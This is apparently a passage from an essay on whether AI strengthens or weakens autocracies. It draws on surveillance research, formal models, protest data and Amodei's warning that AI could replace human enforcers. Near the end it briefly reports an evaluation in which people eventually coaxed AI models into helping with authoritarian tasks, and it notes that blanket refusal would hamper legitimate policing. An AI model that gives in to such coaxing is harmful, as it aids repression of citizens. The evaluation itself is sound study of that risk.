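False alarms matter politically only if they make trouble for the regime, and some regimes tolerate many of them. Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have reason to accept many false positives to avoid a single false negative, even to the point of mass internment. She thinks the COVID lockdowns provoked protests in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Surveillance may meet little opposition if it harms only a small minority and seems to everyone else to reduce street crime. Roberts added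 that more accurate AI might cause less backlash and so strengthen surveillance. A regime will always have to set a threshold, but that choice will do it less harm if there are fewer errors.

The calibration argument also offers a reason for the ruler's ignorance, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the panopticon bluff. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether the guard was watching. People who believe that the state's AI sees everything will behave well even where it sees very little. But they will also feign loyalty, and the ruler may mistake their obedience for support.

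### Other ways of finding out

Rulers have sources of information besides cameras and social media. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov studied party and secret-police archives from communist countries and concluded that some of these regimes solved their information problem. In a 2023 interview for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said citizens' complaints were especially reliable. Somebody who writes to the government about unpaid wages or housing has no reason to pretend to be content. Officials in Eastern Europe learned to treat a fall in complaints as a warning, because people who no longer trusted the government stopped writing to it and were more likely to protest.

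In Dimitrov's account of 1989, Bulgaria's leaders knew in extraordinary detail how unpopular they were, unlike Ceaușescu in the balcony story. They lost power because a weak economy left them too little money to buy people off and because too few people still feared them.

Petitions can give a ruler much of the information that is lost when censors delete posts. A private letter doesn't help unhappy citizens find one another, so a ruler can encourage people to write to an office about the same grievances that censors remove from the internet. AI could presumably help officials sort the letters. In March 2023 China moved its national complaints bureau directly under the State Council, the country's cabinet. Dimitrov took this as a sign that the leadership still preferred complaints to protests.

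This solution depends on trust, which AI may erode. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, suggest, with little direct evidence, that people who know they are being watched and censored may lose confidence in the institutions responsible. If so, heavy surveillance could stop people from making the complaints that made surveillance less necessary. Complaints are also a poor source of information where trust was already low. Dimitrov found that communist regimes received few complaints from ethnic minorities and recruited few informers among them, and turned to repression and forced assimilation. Farrell's spiral is most plausible in such places, because officials there have the least information to help them correct a prejudice.

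Rulers can also monitor behaviour, such as travel, purchases and phone contacts, which is harder to fake than opinions. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, cites a 2020 study by Xu Xu which found that more digital surveillance led to more targeted repression. This suggests that governments learn something about their opponents from the data. But behaviour doesn't always reveal intentions. Dimitrov says this is why China still needs human informants to interpret what its cameras and social media monitoring collect.

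### Rulers who don't need to know

It is also possible that an ignorant ruler is in less danger than the dictator's dilemma implies. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, study this with a formal model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both begin with the same probability *p* that the ruler is popular, and both then watch for a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets the crowd. An unpopular ruler gets it with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer too. After seeing the crowd, both sides believe the ruler is popular with probability

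*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The ruler can now pay to mobilise the security forces, which prevents any challenge, or save the expense. If the ruler does not mobilise them, the opposition mounts a challenge whenever the probability that the ruler is unpopular exceeds the cost of trying. The challenge succeeds only if the ruler really is unpopular.

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and the opposition loses 0.3 by mounting a challenge, on a scale where holding power is worth 1. Under mild repression, with *q* at 0.1, a cheering crowd raises the probability that the ruler is popular to 87 per cent. The opposition doesn't mount a challenge, and the ruler is safe without soldiers. Under moderate repression, with *q* at 0.5, the probability is only 57 per cent, and the opposition is willing to mount a challenge. If the ruler would still lose a lot by mobilising soldiers, the ruler may gamble that the cheers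 are sincere, and will lose power 43 per cent of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu was in this situation.

Under severe repression, with *q* at 0.9, the ruler learns almost nothing from the crowd. But a very repressive state already has its security forces on the payroll, so mobilising them costs little. The ruler sends them out whether or not there is a threat, and survives. Ignorance is therefore most dangerous to the ruler when repression is moderate. Elections that the ruler manipulates but could still lose can reduce the danger at those levels, because a victory that might be genuine discourages the opposition. The published version of *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) adds that such manipulation can allow a ruler to repress more.

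The model does not include AI, but AI could make it easier for a ruler to mobilise against threats. If police can use software to see where a crowd is forming and who is in it, the ruler can respond to every possible threat and has less need to know which ones are real. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition is weak but points in that direction. Easier control could then make up for poor information about the ruler's popularity. The model also leaves out everything else a government needs to know, such as whether a disease is spreading or a bank is solvent, and easier policing would not improve that information.

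## What each view implies about how long autocracies last

### Control and judgement combined

AI could help a regime contain its opponents while also making the regime's decisions worse. How long the regime lasts would then depend on the size of each effect.

A regime's risk of falling in a given year is roughly the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that the regime fails to survive it. Better judgement makes a crisis less likely, and better control improves the regime's chance of surviving one. Suppose a regime without AI has a 10 per cent chance of a crisis each year and loses power in 40 per cent of crises. Its yearly risk of falling is 4 per cent, close to the real average for autocracies since 2000. The 10 and 40 per cent figures are invented, as are the other figures in the table, which show how AI might affect such a regime.

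| Effect of AI | Chance of a crisis each year | Chance of falling in a crisis | Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Better control, better judgement | 7% | 20% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Better control, worse judgement | 15% | 20% | 3% | 54% |
| Worse control, better judgement | 7% | 60% | 4.2% | 42% |
| Worse control, worse judgement | 15% | 60% | 9% | 15% |

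If AI improves a regime's control but worsens its judgement, the regime has 50% more crises than it would without AI, but still lasts longer. Its opponents are less able to remove it, even when it has governed disastrously. If AI improves the regime's judgement but weakens its control, the regime lasts about as long as it would without AI, but its citizens live through fewer disasters and have a better chance of ending the regime in a crisis.

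Control and judgement affect each other. Bad decisions that lose a war or empty the treasury can leave a ruler unable to pay the police. Software that prevents small protests also removes warnings that might have helped the ruler avoid a large one. A regime could therefore have better control for some years and then lose it because of its own mistakes.

Farrell and colleagues accept that surveillance could work well in the short run, but think that uncorrected prejudice will lead to resentment and eventually to unrest. They worry that before then, software that amplifies nationalist beliefs could strengthen officials who want to seize territory, and that China's treatment of the Uyghurs could become much worse. They therefore advise democracies against feeding false data to autocracies, even to weaken a rival.

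In the cycle that Beraja and colleagues describe, control would keep improving, because each round of unrest leads to spending that improves the software. Feldstein describes a continuing struggle, which leaves opponents more room to catch up. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in 2020 as *The Digital Dictators*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright come closest to predicting both better control and better judgement. They argue that leaders can use digital tools to find underperforming officials, and cite research which found that Chinese censors leave up posts about local corruption for this purpose.

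If a regime falls, democracy may not follow. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) lists one autocracy in Kyrgyzstan that ended in 2005 and another that began the same year, and it lists a similar succession in Guinea in 2008. In Egypt, a new autocracy began in 2013, two years after protesters brought down the old one. Carrozza and colleagues add that once a government has connected facial recognition to its national identity database, a successor will find the system hard to dismantle. AI could therefore make autocracy last longer in a country even if no single autocrat stays in power for long.

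### Whether a ruler must know what people think

Farrell's side of the debate has to show that rulers' ignorance endangers their regimes. The other side can accept that rulers are ignorant of a good deal, as long as their police are effective. Both can cite the end of "zero-Covid", China's policy of stopping every outbreak with lockdowns and quarantine.

Local officials enforced the policy for almost three years. In October 2022 banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and in November protests broke out in many cities. They became known as the White Paper protests because people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the start of the pandemic. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters and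 suppressed public discussion of what had happened.

Earlier in 2022, Farrell and colleagues had described zero-Covid as successful by one crude measure, the number of infections, while lockdowns left people hungry and the economy in trouble. Leaders who watched that number could easily have missed how angry people were. Carrozza and colleagues point out that the protests also developed over months despite heavy censorship. But the Communist Party survived and was soon able to punish people who had defied it.

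The leaders may have understood the anger quite well and thought the policy was worth it. There is little sign that AI misled them, and economic and administrative strain was pushing them to change course anyway. But the protests probably gave them information that was hard to ignore. If better surveillance had prevented the protests, the leaders might have kept a failing policy for longer. AI would then have improved their control while worsening their judgement, without any error in the software.

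After the protests that began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979 in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand".

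The cameras did not prevent a mass uprising, but they were a tool for enforcing a dress code, so their failure to stop millions of protesters is weak evidence of what a system like China's could do. The uprising also suggests that a ruler can survive being hated, and perhaps being surprised, if enough armed men obey orders. This is the severe repression in Gehlbach and colleagues' model, where the ruler hardly needs to know who is loyal.

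### Digital repression and survival

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that autocracies with more digital repression last longer. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but nearly 25 years after that. Of the 91 dictatorships that lasted more than a year and were in power at some point between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed. Those that survived used significantly more digital repression on average than those that collapsed.

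These figures are weak evidence about AI. Weak dictatorships that fell around the end of the Cold War are missing from the post-2000 group, which might explain part of the increase in lifespan. Secure, wealthy regimes also have more time and money to build censorship systems, so security may lead to digital repression rather than the other way round.

Another problem with comparing survivors and fallen regimes is that digital repression increased almost everywhere over the period. The average for a regime that fell in 2003 covers only the early years, when there was little social media to censor, while a survivor's average also covers the later years. The five regimes with the least digital repression in Frantz and colleagues' ranking, those in Liberia, Ghana, Georgia, Haiti and Mexico, had all fallen by 2004.

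The same three scholars addressed some of these problems in the working paper. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns, filtering and social media monitoring, into one index, and controlled for the year, income per head, regime type and the government's technical capacity. A one-point increase on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. The average risk was 3.7 per cent. Over twenty years, that difference would raise a regime's chance of survival from 47 to 62 per cent.

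But this result was not significant under either of two more conventional statistical methods. Frantz and colleagues also compared each regime with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between regimes, such as oil wealth or a strong ruling party. When a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse did not change detectably. They call their results "mixed". The comparison within regimes is the better test of cause and effect, but with only 41 collapses it could easily miss a real effect.

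The evidence on protest is somewhat stronger. When a regime moved up one point on the index, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. In Cambodia the number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, after the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team". The government also used brute force, so the internet measures can explain only part of the fall.

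None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. South Sudan and Myanmar score higher on the index than China because a government can score highly by switching off the internet. A high score also doesn't guarantee survival. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest score and fell in 2011. The rulers of Sudan, Syria and Bangladesh, all in the top quarter of the ranking, have fallen since the data ended in 2017.

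Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has more recent figures on protests in China, where AI is used much more widely. Its China Dissent Monitor counts protests using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) reports 1,392 events in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier and the sixth yearly increase in a row. Carrozza and colleagues cite the monitor as evidence that dissent has kept rising as digital control has increased.

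The numbers have since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) records 846 events for the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. In *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported 948 events for the third quarter, about a third fewer than a year earlier.

Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". From March to June, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were down by an estimated 50 per cent. The loss of those posts would account for the whole drop in the second quarter if every protest left exactly one post on Douyin and no other trace. But many protests probably leave several posts, and some reach the monitor by other routes, so halving the posts should reduce the count by less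 than half. Some of the decline may therefore reflect fewer protests.

The counts show that many people in China still protest in public. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 per cent of the protests and homeowners 27 per cent, typically over unpaid wages or housing. The counts can't show how many protests there would have been without AI. They also don't measure how much each protest threatens the party, and a hundred small wage disputes may threaten it less than one demonstration about who should govern. An increase in protests could also result from a worse economy, with surveillance as effective as before.

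### People who carry out orders

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could create autocracies that would be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out repression. In Iran, for example, the regime needed thousands of people to fire on crowds. In a passage that Truex quotes, Amodei writes that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that AI could remove the need for these people, and with it the limits. He writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, and considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

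Amodei's argument goes further than Feldstein's argument about cost, in which the ruler still needs officers to make arrests. If the ruler could do without officers, none could refuse to defend the palace against a crowd, and a coup would require control of the software. The ruler could then stay in power despite being wrong about almost everything, and the errors that Farrell and colleagues describe would harm everyone else.

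Existing systems are far from replacing the people who carry out repression. Police can use facial recognition to identify whom to arrest, but they still have to make the arrest. Frantz and colleagues found that when autocracies increased digital repression, they also used more torture and political killing. They suggest that governments use the technology to choose their victims more precisely. If so, digital repression has so far given the people who carry out this violence more to do.

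China, too, still relies on people to watch other people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance chiefly to the party's organisation and its large network of informants, with technology in a supporting role. Carrozza and colleagues describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. These people can warn a neighbour or fail to report something, so the ruler still has a principal-agent problem. But an informant deciding whether to pass on gossip faces a much easier decision than a soldier deciding whether to shoot. China's dependence on informants therefore shows that AI has not replaced human judgement in surveillance, but it is weaker evidence on whether software could one day replace human obedience.

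That would require machines that can use force as well as software that can give orders. Both would have to obey, and Harari has doubts about that. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse, which would restore some of the restraint that Amodei fears losing. In the *Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall asked AI models to help with authoritarian tasks. According to Truex, Hall found that people could eventually coax the models into helping. Police who investigate ordinary crime also ask for help with many of the same tasks, according to Molly Roberts, so a model that refused them all would be useless to a democratic police force.

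Roberts and Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed about Amodei's essay, don't think AI is bound to favour either side. Roberts expects dissidents to keep finding ways round surveillance and the government to respond with more of it, which the public may eventually object to. AI could also do some of the work of the civic organisations that China has suppressed. A few people could use it to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, without having to meet or hire anyone. Pan adds that social media helped people coordinate but did not bring the democratisation many had expected.

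The comparison with earlier technologies is reasonable for AI that helps people watch, write or search, since both rulers and their opponents can use it. It is less reassuring for AI that replaces soldiers. Dissidents with chatbots can't do much against an army that never refuses an order, and the printing press and social media didn't give rulers that kind of army.

### Why hybrid regimes may gain most

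Few autocrats have had a police state like East Germany's. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate of one security officer or informant for every 40 people in North Korea, compared with one for every 5,090 in Iraq under Saddam Hussein and one for every 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré. A ruler like Habré has much more to gain from automated surveillance than one who already has a large network of informants.

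For this reason, Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help hybrid regimes, and other governments that are becoming more authoritarian, more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building its surveillance system on an existing network of officials and informants. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, software and training as a package, often described as a "safe city" project. Carrozza and colleagues list Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested governments.

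There is good evidence that this market exists. By 2020 the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and Israeli, Italian and American firms were also selling it. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that digital tools are associated with a higher risk of democratic decline in fragile democracies. This is another correlation, however, and it may arise because leaders who already plan to weaken democracy have more reason to buy the tools. Carrozza and colleagues do not compare how much control the two kinds of regime gained from AI, so their claim remains a plausible prediction.

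Their own account of China suggests that surveillance there works partly because of neighbourhood committees, so a government that buys only the cameras may get much less for its money. Buyers may also depend on their suppliers. Pan told Truex that China could cut off other governments by restricting its models to domestic use. Many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, and the threat is weaker for models already released.

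Still, hybrid regimes have two features that make the prediction more likely to be right. First, their rulers can lose elections, which is how 19 of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017 ended, often after mass protests. A modest improvement in control could decide a close contest in a hybrid regime but would change little in a country like North Korea. Second, hybrid regimes still have some opposition parties and critical newspapers, which can reveal mistakes that the software misses. Their rulers could therefore gain control at first without losing much information, but they would lose more if they used that control to silence the parties and newspapers.
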